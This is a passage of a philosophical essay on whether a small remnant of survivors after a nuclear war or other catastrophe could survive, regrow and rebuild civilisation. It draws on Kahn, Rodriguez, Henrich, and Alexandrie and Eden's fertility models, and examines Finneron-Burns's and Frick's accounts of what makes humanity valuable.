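Long before Parfit compared his two wars, American military planners were asking whether survivors could recover. The best known of them, Herman Kahn, worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded by the US Air Force. His 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* grew out of twelve hours of lectures at Princeton, according to *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter 2010). Kahn thought people found it comforting to believe that a nuclear war would kill everyone, because then they did not have to think about other outcomes. One of his tables, headed "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States", pairs numbers of American dead with the years the economy would need to recover.

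| American dead | Years of economic recuperation |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

Kahn then asked whether the survivors would envy the dead. His answer was no, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* (2005). He thought that with adequate preparations, most survivors and their descendants could still have "normal and happy lives".

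Kahn called every row tragic, so the table is not a list of successes. But he treated every row, even the last, as a state the country could recover from. The United States had about 180 million people in 1960, so the 160 million dead in that row would have left roughly one American in nine.

The rows also follow a pattern of about one year of recuperation for every two million dead. If all 180 million Americans died, the same pattern would give a recuperation time of about a century, even though nobody would be left to recover. The pattern must therefore fail somewhere between one survivor in nine and none, and the remnants in this debate fall within that range.

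Kahn based his optimism mainly on the Soviet Union's recovery from the Second World War. The country lost most of its armed forces and a third of its wealth, and the Germans occupied an area with 40% of its people and industry, but it rebuilt in six years. In *Economic Recovery* (1965), the economist Jack Hirshleifer expected a period of privation after a nuclear war but likewise found nothing in the historical record to justify pessimism about eventual recovery.

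The countries in that record recovered while much of the world around them was still working. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report for the US Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, points out that the outside world could bring help or further danger, but a remnant of all humanity would have no outside world. The report says that a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy in favourable circumstances. But the survivors would not be a cross-section of the country, since rural people would be more likely to live, and some key industrial skills would be missing.

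Kahn's biographer Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi thinks it was foolish to play down the scientific uncertainty about survival after a war. The *Examiner*'s reviewer calls this unfair, because Kahn was open about the gaps in his analysis and said no policymaker could comfortably go to war based on it. Both points can be true. In *I am not going to explain how much of my courtship doctrine*, the science fiction critic James Nicoll (2014) observes that Kahn's charts of past wars include a line for unexpected gaps in military performance, but his charts of future wars do not.

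### Staying alive through the first generation

Before a remnant can rebuild, it has to survive the collapse itself. Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, considers three catastrophes and judges how likely each is to end in extinction within about a generation:

- If half of humanity dies but roads, buildings and the climate are unharmed, extinction is "exceedingly unlikely".
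- If 90% die, in a war that also wrecks infrastructure and brings on a nuclear winter, it is "very unlikely".
- If 99.99% die, leaving about 800,000 people after a worse winter and an attack with biological weapons, it is "fairly unlikely", though Rodriguez is less sure of this.

She guesses that the chance of extinction passes 50% somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even without damage to infrastructure or the climate.

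Rodriguez argues that the dead would leave behind full shops and warehouses, which could feed the survivors for one to ten years while they learn to farm or fish. Many would already know how, since one to two billion people live by subsistence farming. But she also cites stories collected by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich about explorers who died in places where local people lived well. More than a hundred fit, well-equipped men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did.

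The rest of Rodriguez's case is a calculation about eight million survivors living in separate groups, each with a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99 to the power of the number of groups. That is about 1 in 3,000 for 800 groups of 10,000 people, 45% for 80 groups of 100,000, and 92% for eight groups of a million. She finds it hard to believe that groups of 100,000 or a million would each face a 99% chance of dying out.

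If 800,000 people survived in groups of 10,000, there would be only 80 groups, and the chance of extinction on the same assumptions would be 45%. Dividing the survivors into smaller groups would lower that chance again, but each group would be more fragile.

The calculation depends heavily on the groups' fates being independent. If there were a 5% chance of something that kills every group, such as a winter longer than anyone can store food for, extinction would be at least 5% likely however many groups there were. Rodriguez acknowledges that her sums understate the danger if the groups' fates are linked. She also worries that survivors might avoid one another for fear of infection and so stay too few to last.

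The four thousand people in the valley fall below the range in which she expects extinction to become more likely than not. No other groups exist to carry on if theirs fails. But they can feed themselves and find partners, which scattered survivors might not be able to do.

### Why estimates of the smallest viable population differ

Rodriguez puts the smallest viable human population at 100 to 1,000 people, near the bottom of the range from 150 to 40,000 that Baum and colleagues report. The estimates vary so widely mainly because researchers plan for different dangers.

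Inbreeding is the easiest danger to quantify. Geneticists describe a population by its effective size, Nₑ, which is usually well below the number of people because some are too old or too young to have children and some families are much larger than others. An isolated population loses 1 ÷ (2Nₑ) of its genetic variation in each generation, which is 1% at an effective size of 50 and 0.1% at 500. Conservation biologists have often used those two sizes as rough minimums for the short and long term, respectively. If the valley's four thousand people had an effective size of 1,000, their descendants would still have about 95% of the variation after a hundred generations.

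Estimates of how many people are needed rise when researchers allow for disasters. In 2014 the anthropologist Cameron Smith calculated that a starship would need 14,000 to 44,000 people for a voyage of five generations, because he allowed for at least one severe catastrophe as well as for inbreeding. Four years later, Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a much longer voyage, of about 6,300 years, and found that 98 people could be enough. Their simulated crew follows strict rules about who may have children with whom, and when. Survivors of a war might lack the records needed to follow such rules, or might not want to follow them.

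Falling below a minimum does not doom a population either. Rodriguez gives the example of today's ten million Ashkenazi Jews, who descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several hereditary diseases, but their numbers grew rapidly. The example is good evidence that a population can grow despite having few genetic founders, but it is poor evidence that a remnant could recover, because those 350 people had millions of neighbours to trade with.

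### Whether small groups forget how to do things

A population can be large enough to avoid inbreeding and still too small to keep its skills. The most debated case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland more than ten thousand years ago. When Europeans arrived, a few thousand people lived there with one of the simplest sets of tools on record, which Henrich counted at about 24 items. Bone tools appear in older archaeological layers but not in more recent ones, and the Tasmanians had also stopped eating most fish.

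Henrich argued in 2004 that the population had become too small to maintain difficult crafts. In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few people get lucky or have a good idea and surpass it. Let α be how much skill a typical copy loses, β how widely the copies vary, and N the number of learners. The average skill then changes in each generation by

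−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

A larger population is more likely to produce a lucky copy, which the next generation can learn from. The craft holds steady or improves only if α ÷ β is no more than 0.577 + ln N, which is about 8.9 for four thousand learners. A craft with a ratio of 8 would survive in the valley, but one with a ratio of 9 would slowly decay, because it needs about 4,550 learners. A craft with a ratio of 10 needs about 12,400. These ratios are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real crafts.

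Critics reject both the model and the history. The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends on how risky their environment is, and that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for theirs. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues added that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents and seldom seek out the best craftsman in the population. If so, population size matters much less. People can also give up a tool because they no longer need it, and archaeologists cannot easily distinguish that from forgetting how to make it.

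Henrich's defenders can point to an experiment that Maxime Derex and colleagues published in 2013. Groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people learned to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at keeping and improving the designs. The experiment shows that the effect can occur, but it is weaker evidence about Tasmania because the players had no parents to teach them and no years of practice.

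A remnant would suffer its most serious losses no matter who is right. Making a microchip or an antibiotic takes many specialists, and a valley of four thousand people cannot supply them, however well each generation copies the last. Writing would help preserve simpler skills in a way Henrich's model leaves out, because a manual on smelting doesn't get worse each time someone reads it. But a manual doesn't teach the feel of the work, so the first few attempts might go badly.

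Tasmania is a more encouraging example of survival. Several thousand people lived there in isolation for about ten thousand years, if the population was usually no larger than when Europeans arrived. British colonisation then killed most of the population, but their descendants live there today. Baum and colleagues doubted that a small population could escape fatal disasters for so long. However, the Tasmanians lived in many separate bands on an island nearly the size of Ireland, which gave them some of the protection that Rodriguez describes.

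### How long rebuilding might take

History gives a rough idea of how long a remnant would need to get from hunting and gathering back to industry. The process has three stages, and no society has gone through all of them in isolation.

The first step in rebuilding is settled farming, which took about 2,000 years to develop from the earliest attempts in the Near East. Philip Riris and colleagues (2024) provide an indirect check on this timescale. They used radiocarbon dates to trace how prehistoric populations in 16 regions fell and recovered over 30,000 years. Most downturns lasted 100 to 500 years, and the longest lasted about 2,000. Populations that had suffered more downturns tended to recover faster, so a civilisation that has been through few may recover more slowly.

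The next stage is the growth from early farming to a complex society with cities, writing and a state. Tobias Wand and Daniel Hoyer (2024) compared 23 regions in a historical database and found that it typically took about 2,500 years.

Industrialisation might take another 500 years. In Europe, the share of workers in farming began to fall around 1500, slowly at first and then quickly after 1800. China cut its share from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, but it could borrow technology from countries that had already industrialised.

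The three stages add up to about 5,000 years. Allowing for the uncertainty in each gives a range from roughly 3,400 to 8,500.

Survivors who kept their crops, animals and farming skills could skip the first 2,000 years. They would also know that germs cause disease and that steam can drive an engine, which took earlier people a very long time to discover. Europeans, for example, could have built wheelbarrows centuries before they did, if someone had thought of it.

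The 5,000-year figure is more doubtful in the other direction. It measures how long each stage took where it happened, so it doesn't account for how often a stage fails to happen. *Homo sapiens* existed for around 200,000 years or more before anyone farmed. Complex states then arose independently several times, which suggests that early farmers have a fair chance of reaching that point. The Industrial Revolution began only once, in Britain, and historians still disagree about why. Later societies would also lack the coal and metal ores that were easiest to reach, although ruined cities would contain a lot of refined metal.

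On the total view, a long delay is a small loss compared with extinction if the population eventually recovers. At ten billion births per century, losing nearly all births for 5,000 years would mean about 500 billion fewer lives. That is more than sixty times the number killed in the 99% war, but only 1/200,000 of the 10¹⁷ future lives in the earlier estimate. The loss becomes comparable to extinction only if the population never grows back.

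### Whether the population grows back

Pettigrew assumes that 80 million survivors become 10 billion within a thousand years, which requires growth of about 0.5% a year. Survivors might not sustain even that rate, because those who could feed larger families might still not want them. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, examine what economists' models of family size imply about this.

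They compare two losses from a disaster: the percentage of people now alive whom it kills, and the percentage of all present and future lives that it prevents or cuts short. They divide the second percentage by the first to get what they call the long-term value ratio. For extinction, both percentages are 100%, so the ratio is 1. A plague that kills half of humanity but reduces the total of all lives by only 5% has a ratio of 0.1. If the plague halves the population permanently, the ratio is close to 1.

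The ratio is meant to guide a donor who cares equally about all generations in a world where governments care mostly about the present. Such governments would fund protection against each risk until an extra pound helped living people equally whichever risk it was spent on. The donor should then support protection against the risk that does the most long-run damage per percentage point of short-run damage. This assumes that governments spend sensibly by their own standards and spend at least some money on protection against every risk.

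Whether a disaster short of extinction can have a ratio as high as 1 depends on how survivors decide how many children to have. Alexandrie and Eden consider three models.

In the Malthusian model, land and other natural resources limit the population. If half of humanity dies, each survivor has twice as much land, earns more and can afford more children. The population then grows back to its old level, where each person has as little land as before. Medieval Europe fits this model quite well. Ordinary people's living standards seem to have risen after the Black Death, though historians dispute by how much, and the population eventually grew back.

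In the social-norms model, couples have as many children as their society considers right. Survivors who think two is the right number will keep having two, however much land they have. If the population falls by half, it will stay at that size for as long as the norm lasts.

The third model, by the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, has no fixed supply of land. People can replace all the capital that workers use, such as machines and buildings. Parents care about their own consumption, how many children they have and how well those children will live. When half the workers die and the machines survive, each remaining worker has more equipment and earns a higher wage. Higher incomes make children easier to afford. But raising a child also takes up working time, 16% of a parent's total in Alexandrie and Eden's version, and parents give up more pay for that time when wages are higher.

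These two effects work in opposite directions. With standard values for the other quantities, the population partly recovers if the disaster kills fewer than about 13% of people. If it kills more, survivors have so few children that the long-run loss is proportionally larger than the original one. The ratio of the long-run loss to the original loss is highest for disasters that kill about 35%. It can't be much above 1 for a 99% loss, because only 1% of the population remains.

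So far the disaster has killed people and spared everything else, as a pandemic might. A war also destroys factories and cities. If it kills half the workers and destroys half the capital, each survivor has the same amount of equipment as before. Output per worker is unchanged, provided that half the workers with half the capital produce half as much, which economists call constant returns to scale. Wages then stay the same, so parents have no economic reason to change family size. The population remains at half its old level even in the Barro-Becker model.

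Applied to Parfit's wars, this reverses his ranking. Suppose the 99% war also destroys 99% of the world's capital, and the population stays at 1% of what it would have been. If F is again the number of future lives under peace, the differences are:

first difference = 0.99 × (8 billion + F)

second difference = 0.01 × (8 billion + F)

The first difference is 99 times the second, the same ratio as when only the people now alive counted. In the earlier formula, r is 0.01. Someone who holds the total view and accepts this forecast should therefore agree with the majority in Schubert and colleagues' plain version, who found the first difference greater. Extinction would still be an immense further loss, because if F is 10¹⁷, the 1% that the remnant keeps is a million billion lives.

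### Can these models hold for thousands of years?

Alexandrie and Eden do not claim that they can. They advise against reading much into their figures for the Barro-Becker model, and one of their own examples gives strange results if the model holds for ever. They imagine saving a life with malaria nets for $5,000 and adding $40,000 of capital, so that the extra person doesn't lower anyone's wages. Under the model, this would make the population permanently larger by one part in eight billion. With an expected 10²⁴ future lives, far more than the estimate used above, every $100 would add about 275 billion people, over a thousand times the published estimate for spending the same money on preventing deadly pandemics. The model is probably leaving something out, since it implies that one family's descendants will remain a fixed share of humanity until the end of time.

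Customs about family size rarely last that long. Taken literally, the social-norms model can predict extinction even without a war. In many countries people now have too few children to replace themselves. If 80 million survivors kept to an average of 1.6 children per woman, their numbers would fall by about a quarter in each generation, to fewer than four thousand within a thousand years.

Survivors would also differ in how many children they had. If 1% of them belonged to communities that doubled every 25 years, as Malthus believed the population of the United States was doing, those 800,000 people would have eight billion descendants in about 330 years. But this growth would require the children to keep their parents' customs, and many might leave. Alexandrie and Eden cite research by Arenberg and colleagues, who argue that inherited differences in family size are not enough to guarantee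 long-run growth.

A more basic objection concerns the kind of economy the survivors would have. Economists generally consider the Malthusian model irrelevant to modern societies, where technology has made land less of a limit and richer people have fewer children. But a remnant that has lost its industry is no longer a modern society. Alexandrie and Eden assume that capital wears out at 5% a year, so without replacement nearly three quarters of it would be gone in 25 years, while the land would remain. The worse the collapse, the closer the survivors would be to the conditions Malthus described, and the more reason there is to expect their numbers to grow.

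Growth of this kind stops at the number of people the survivors' technology can feed. The world had about one billion people in 1800, when most of them farmed without engines or artificial fertiliser. If a remnant recovered to that level but never passed it, its population would be roughly an eighth of what peace would have sustained. On the total view, the difference between peace and the remnant would then be about seven times the difference between the remnant and extinction, as long as people lived equally well in both worlds. A Malthusian recovery in numbers therefore supports Parfit's ranking only if technology recovers as well.

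Constant returns to scale are doubtful too. An economy with 1% of the workers can support far less specialization and has far fewer people looking for new ideas. Alexandrie and Eden set aside the effect of population on technological progress, and including it could make a small remnant poorer, slower to recover, or both. This objection weakens the claim that the loss would be exactly proportional, but it gives no reason to expect recovery.

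Over still longer periods, the limits Malthus described might return for everyone. Alexandrie and Eden suggest that evolution might favour people who want large families, or that artificial intelligence might let machine labour multiply until energy or land runs short. Human cloning, or copying minds onto computers, could also make today's models of parenthood obsolete. If natural resources eventually set the size of every population, a war would reduce the population only temporarily unless it also ruined those resources. For example, permanently destroying half the farmland could permanently halve the population.

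### The values of a rebuilt civilisation

Even a remnant that regains its numbers and technology might not regain what made the lost future worth having. Its descendants might keep slaves, or they might treat one another and other animals far better than people do now.

Let v be the value of the rebuilt future as a fraction of the value of the future that peace would have brought. If r is the chance of recovery, the remnant keeps an expected share r × v of the future's value. On the total view, the second difference is greater than the first only if this share is above about one half. With a 90% chance of recovery and a rebuilt future half as good, the share is 0.45, so the first difference is greater.

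Historians disagree about how much values would vary if history ran again. Ian Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), argues that a society's values largely follow from how it gets its energy. Foragers tend to share and to dislike being ruled. Farmers accept kings, landlords and the authority of men over women, because farming societies with such hierarchies outcompeted the others. People in industrial societies come to value equality again and tolerate much less violence. If Morris is right, the survivors' descendants might first have to live through two or three thousand years of lords and serfs, but once they had rebuilt industry their values would probably be much like those of industrial societies now, and v would be close to 1.

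The philosopher William MacAskill puts more weight on chance. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he draws on the work of the historian Christopher Leslie Brown to argue that a world as rich as today's could easily have kept slavery. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, while the trade was still profitable, after a long campaign that began with a small group of Quakers. The Netherlands also had a modern commercial economy but no comparable movement. If MacAskill is right, a rebuilt civilisation might keep slavery too.

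If a society's values depend on chance, a rebuilt society's values would not necessarily be worse than today's. They probably would be worse if today's values are unusually good compared with those that other histories would have produced, just as the children of very tall parents are usually shorter than their parents. But our impression that today's values are unusually good is weak evidence that they are, because nearly every society has thought the same of its own values, including societies that kept slaves.

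The catastrophe could make survivors' values better or worse. Rodriguez expects hoarding and violent conflict over supplies in the early years, and groups that survived by ruthlessness might teach it to their children. But disasters can also discredit the ideas that led to them. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, three years after the deadliest war in history ended. That was possible because there were still governments to vote for it, and a remnant might have none.

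If the survivors' new values were better, with v at 1.2, and recovery were 90% likely, the remnant could be expected to keep 108% of the future's value. With a large enough F, the total view would then awkwardly imply that the 99% war is better than peace. Someone who holds the total view can reply that nobody could be confident of such a forecast, and that values can also improve in peacetime, without nearly eight billion deaths. The second reply is stronger because it gives a reason to doubt that v is above 1 at all. People at peace would have just as long to learn, by other means, whatever the survivors could learn from the catastrophe.

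If the rebuilt civilisation were instead as miserable as the oligarchy Pettigrew imagines, v would be negative. On the total view, a better chance of recovery would then make the 99% war worse.

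## Survivors who are too few, have lost their reason, or remember nothing

The survivors considered so far could think, remembered that there had been a world before the catastrophe, and were usually numerous enough for their population to grow. Philosophers have also imagined survivors who lack one of these advantages. Finneron-Burns describes a handful of survivors who can never repopulate the Earth, and a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason. Frick describes successive generations, each unaware that anyone came before it.

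*Homo sapiens* survives in all three cases. So does humanity, if it means all living human beings, which is roughly the Cambridge English Dictionary's definition. Finneron-Burns thinks this definition misses what people care about, and defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On her definition, humanity has ended if people lose their reason, culture or ability to flourish, however many are still alive.

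Part of Finneron-Burns's evidence is the way other philosophers talk. Toby Ord writes about "our potential". Finneron-Burns remarks that she is forty, can expect to live about 43 more years, and is unlikely to make a scientific discovery or sing at the Royal Opera House. So the potential Ord means must belong to something that outlasts her and everyone else now alive. That seems right, but it doesn't show that this thing needs reason or flourishing to exist, since a football club also outlasts its players and can still exist after decades of playing badly.

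### Cherishing humanity without wanting more people

Frick explains why humanity has final value by pointing to people's capacity for complex language and rational thought, their sensitivity to moral reasons, their ability to make and appreciate art, music and science, and their sense of history. Other animals can be happy, but none that we know of has this combination of abilities.

Frick wants to explain why humanity should continue without implying that the Earth should be as full as possible. Suppose 100 trillion happy people could either live all at once, spread over many planets, and then die out, or live over a million years, at ten billion per century. If their lives are equally good, the total view ranks these histories equally, but most people would probably prefer the long one.

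According to Frick, wanting as much of a thing as possible is only one way of responding to its value. People can also cherish, protect or savour it without having to want more of it. Someone who loves the Great Sphinx of Giza wants it to last, but needn't want a second one. Mogensen compares this with the philosopher G. A. Cohen's conservatism, a bias towards keeping what is valuable even when something better could replace it. Frick adds the condition that humanity should survive in a flourishing state and not just "grimly" soldier on.

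Finneron-Burns, who supplies the Sphinx example, thinks it doesn't work for people. There is only one humanity, so nobody can want more instances of it. Even groups on different planets would together make up one humanity. There can be more human beings, but if cherishing them doesn't commit anyone to wanting more of them, it doesn't commit anyone to having children, and without children humanity dies out. Frick told her that he does not intend this conclusion. The Sphinx can stand for thousands of years with nothing added, whereas humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the ones that die.

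This comparison is a weaker objection to Frick than it seems. A forester who loves a wood has a reason to plant as many seedlings as the wood needs, but no reason to plant up the neighbouring fields. Likewise, someone who cherishes humanity has a reason to want a next generation large enough to keep humanity going, but that reason doesn't extend to a larger one. Frick's view therefore supports creating new people without supporting a larger population.

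Frick still has to say how many people are enough, and his answer matters greatly for a remnant. If four thousand people in a valley could replace themselves for a million years and live well, they might preserve nearly everything he values. On the total view, they would preserve one part in 2.5 million of the value of ten billion people living equally well for the same time.

Mogensen also questions whether humanity deserves to be cherished. Cohen meant his conservatism to apply only to things that are valuable on the whole, which excludes an unjust institution even if it has some good features. Human beings are capable of profound evil. The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust, it "now would not be a special tragedy" if humankind ended. Frick could reply that only creatures who understand moral reasons can defy them, so the capacity for evil comes with one of the abilities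 he values, but that doesn't show that the good outweighs the evil.

Mogensen also points out that other species and whole ecosystems may deserve to last for their own sake, and that human industry is destroying many of them. Over the past 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have died out at least as fast as animals did in the five mass extinctions. Anyone who cherishes them might see one advantage in a remnant of a few thousand people, because it would leave most of the planet alone.

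### Too few to start again

The last man and woman in Finneron-Burns's first case cannot rebuild the population, but they still have their reason and whatever culture two people can remember, such as a language or two, some songs, a recipe for bread and some history. Orchestras, hospitals and everything else that requires more people are permanently lost.

Suppose the couple and their descendants number twenty in all before the family dies out, and all twenty have good lives. On the total view, this is better than immediate extinction by the value of twenty good lives. But if peace would have led to 10¹⁷ future lives, the catastrophe has still prevented all but one in five million billion of them. Someone who holds the total view can therefore be almost as disappointed as Finneron-Burns expects most people to be.

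The final-value view leads to a similar verdict for a different reason. While the couple and their children live, there are beings who can talk, make music and tell right from wrong, so something of final value still exists. But Frick wants to sustain humanity into the future, and this family can only delay extinction by a few generations. On his view, their small number is a problem only because it prevents them from lasting.

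Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity has already gone extinct, because so small a population is unlikely to flourish or to continue scientific or cultural progress. The first reason is weak, because she counts social relationships as part of flourishing, and two people who love each other and their children have some. Her conclusion therefore depends mostly on the second reason, although her short definition doesn't mention progress.

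If progress is necessary, the definition excludes too many people. Suppose everyone else on Earth had died while the Tasmanians were cut off from the mainland and, if anything, losing tools. Several thousand people would still have spoken languages, raised families and told stories, and it would be absurd to say that humanity was extinct. A more plausible definition would require a living culture, whether or not it advances. The couple might fail even that test, though only gradually, since a culture needs people to pass it on to.

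### Human bodies without reason

In the second case, a virus spreads across the Earth and removes people's ability to reason. They are still *Homo sapiens*, but they can no longer use complex language, make art or music, or discover anything. Nobody can read, even if the libraries are undamaged. Finneron-Burns says humanity has ended, because without these abilities people would not really differ from any other animal species.

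She argues that anyone who cares mainly about Sidgwick's ideal goods (the sciences, the arts and moral progress) should agree that this outcome is no better than extinction. Her conclusion follows if the loss is permanent. Frick's view leads to nearly the same conclusion, because the virus removes almost everything on his list of what makes humanity special.

The total view can give a very different answer. Most of the infected would presumably starve, since farming takes planning. But suppose ten million people live by foraging in each century, instead of the ten billion who would have lived at peace, and each life contains a tenth as much well-being. Over a billion years, their total well-being would equal that of 10 trillion people living at peace. That is a ten-thousandth of what peace would have brought, but 500 billion times as much as the twenty good lives in the first case. Anyone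 who would rather humanity ended with that thinking, singing couple than continued for a billion years as contented foragers must reject the total view. The total view could also rank the survival of the infected below extinction, if hunger and disease made their lives bad on the whole.

Humans could also lose their reason gradually, for example by coming to depend entirely on technology. Mogensen discusses the Eloi in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, the small, simple people a traveller meets in the year 802,701. The traveller concludes that their ancestors made life so comfortable that strength and intelligence stopped being useful, and that the species then lost both.

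According to narrow perfectionism, a theory developed by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, what is good for its own sake is the full development of the capacities central to human nature. People infected by the virus fall far short of their nature, but an Eloi does not if evolution has removed the higher faculties. The theory then seems to imply that the loss of those faculties is not regrettable, which Mogensen finds hard to believe. Frick's view avoids this problem because it values the abilities themselves, so their loss is bad whether a virus removes them in a week or evolution removes them over 800,000 years.

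All these verdicts change if the virus spares children born later. Those children could reason, but their parents couldn't teach them to speak, read or plant crops, or tell them what the ruined cities were for.

### Every generation starts from nothing

Frick imagines human beings continuing to exist in separate generations, each starting from scratch with no knowledge that any other has existed. He says that the species survives, but that "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". He doesn't say what would have to continue for humanity to survive.

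Suppose machines feed and protect each new set of infants, then leave before the children are old enough to remember them. These people would have normal brains and might number in the billions. They would probably invent a language, as deaf children in Nicaragua did without adult teaching after schools began bringing them together in the late 1970s. But the Nicaraguan sign language became much richer when younger children learned it from older ones and built on it, and Frick's people could never do that across generations. They might have songs, jokes, friendships and rules about fairness, but they wouldn't have calculus, which took many generations to develop from counting.

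On the total view, ignorance of the past matters only if it makes lives worse or fewer. It probably would, since each generation would have to relearn which berries are poisonous. But if the machines also supplied food and medicine, and everyone was as happy as people would otherwise have been, the total view implies that nothing would be lost. That is hard to accept, so this is the best of the three cases for testing whether anything besides well-being matters.

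Frick sees the loss as serious but partial. The sense of history has gone and science never gets far, but art, rational thought and sensitivity to moral reasons remain. He says that "a lot" of what we mean by humanity has gone, which suggests that some remains.

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, gives a different account of what is missing. He argues that from an impersonal point of view it doesn't matter exactly when humanity disappears. The reasonable concern is local and personal, because people want successors who will think about them and their work after they die. Frick's generations have plenty of successors, but none who will think about them. If Lenman is right, they lack the main thing a person could reasonably want from the future, though they are spared the disappointment because they don't know anyone will come after them.

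Finneron-Burns discusses this case to show that Frick distinguishes humanity from the mere existence of human beings. She suggests that the people in it lack, among other things, connections to those who lived before and will live after them, but she doesn't say whether humanity has ended. Her definition could support either answer. These people have bodies and reason, can flourish, and make their own culture. Humanity therefore survives if any culture counts, but if the culture must be inherited, humanity ends and a new one begins in every generation. She never requires a particular culture, so the first reading fits her words better, but it leaves out the connections she thinks Frick had in mind.

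### What humanity is and what makes it valuable

Finneron-Burns recommends her definition partly because it reflects what many people value about humanity. This builds the value into the meaning of the word, with the odd result that humanity cannot survive in a terrible condition. She describes a world in which every human life is wretched and concludes that humanity has ended there, though the people in it might write poems about their misery. If life improved a century later, her definition would imply that humanity had gone extinct and then come back, even though the same families still lived in the same towns.

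Her method also makes it easy to turn a disagreement about values into a disagreement about who exists. Someone who thinks religious faith is the best thing about human beings could use it to argue that humanity ends with the last believer.

In her defence, some ordinary words do describe and evaluate at once. "Friendship" is one, since two people who wish each other harm don't have even a bad friendship. Mogensen also thinks that when people ask whether human survival is valuable, the right meaning of "human" depends on why they are asking. Someone who wants existing things of value to last will look for descendants who resemble people alive today. Someone who mainly wants good values to guide the future might accept very strange descendants, provided they became strange for the right reasons.

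But people can state those interests openly without changing the meaning of "humanity". Finneron-Burns herself notes that Frick's view is ambiguous about what would happen if flourishing ended. Humanity might cease to exist, or it might continue without its value. She says that on either reading, Frick should accept that extinction would not be bad in her case of universal misery. If the choice makes no difference to that conclusion, it seems clearer to say that humanity has survived and lost its value. Nobody seems to have published a reply to her definition.

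### How many people are enough

Finneron-Burns accepts that the number of survivors needed to make up humanity is vague, and compares the question to how many grains of sand make a heap. She treats the lack of a clear answer as evidence against defining humanity as all living human beings. But that definition does give a clear answer, since it makes one survivor enough. The number is vague only for someone who already thinks two people are too few.

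Her own definition is vague in more ways, because reason, culture and flourishing all come in degrees. This need not be a serious fault, since people can tell when a forest has gone without knowing exactly how many trees make one. Vagueness causes trouble only when much depends on which side of the line a case falls. If 300 survivors counted as humanity and 299 did not, and only humanity deserved saving, one death could change what everyone else should do. It is more reasonable to let the value at stake vary gradually with how much has survived, which requires no exact number.

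A more useful question about numbers is whether the group can last. A couple falls below every estimate of the smallest viable population, but the four thousand people in the valley exceed some estimates.

### People who cannot reason

Finneron-Burns defines humanity, understood as human bodies with reason, as a collective, and a collective can have a feature that some of its members lack. A forest gives shade even though it includes seedlings too small to give any. The definition therefore need not exclude newborn babies, people with advanced dementia or people with severe intellectual disabilities. A man who has never spoken still belongs to a family and a town of people who talk about him and care for him. On this reading, the virus ends humanity only because it leaves nobody able to reason.

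This reply settles who belongs to humanity today, but it leaves a puzzle about the infected. In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams (2006) points out that when people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they try to rescue them without needing to know more. He contrasts this with Peter Singer's view that killing a human being is usually more serious than killing another animal because of abilities such as self-awareness and rationality, which individuals may or may not have. Williams thinks that belonging to the human species is itself a reason, whatever abilities the individual has.

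People do seem to think this way. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's practical ethics blog, they are much more willing to help a human with a severe mental disability than a chimpanzee, even if they believe the chimpanzee is more intelligent and can suffer more. The blog treats this as prejudice, so it is evidence of what people care about but doesn't prove them right. Still, if the building were full of people infected by the virus, most of us would try to get them out. Finneron-Burns relies on Williams elsewhere to explain why human bodies matter. If loyalty to our own kind is a good reason to include bodies in the definition, it is also a reason to doubt that humanity is over when billions of our kind are alive but unable to think.

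She could answer that whom to rescue and whether humanity has survived are separate questions. They are, but that makes whether humanity has survived less important than the word "extinct" suggests.

### Whether the survivors' own lives still matter

Finneron-Burns's earlier work implies that the last couple on Earth would still count, although telling them that humanity is already extinct may sound like saying they don't. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), she considers four possible objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to people who already exist, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that only the last two are admissible under contractualism, on which, roughly, an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject.

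So the couple's hunger and grief matter in full, while the end of civilisation matters only through its effects on them and on others who already exist. The two articles are consistent, because the earlier one is about which acts are wrong and the later one is about what humanity is. But together they imply that judging humanity to have ended gives little guidance on how to act, and doesn't excuse leaving the couple to starve.

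In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek object that Finneron-Burns and Frick both assume that merely possible people cannot be harmed by never existing and so have no claim to exist. If that assumption is false, whoever caused the catastrophe may also have wronged all the descendants the dead would have had.

Finneron-Burns sees a possible conflict between humanity and its members. Drastic cuts in consumption to limit climate change might help humanity last longer but make people now alive worse off, and she isn't sure whether the value of humanity could outweigh their suffering. The conflict could be more personal for a remnant. A group of fifty survivors might have a chance of lasting only if the women had more children than they wanted. The couple who cannot repopulate the Earth however many children they have would not face this choice.

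### Culture and science without human beings

Finneron-Burns also considers the reverse case, in which human beings disappear but their culture and science continue. Everyone might upload their mind to a computer, keeping their memories, skills, values and consciousness. Or artificial intelligence might become conscious and take over the work of discovery. These minds could go on studying physics and composing operas. They might have far more free time than humans, and could outlive them because they would never catch a disease.

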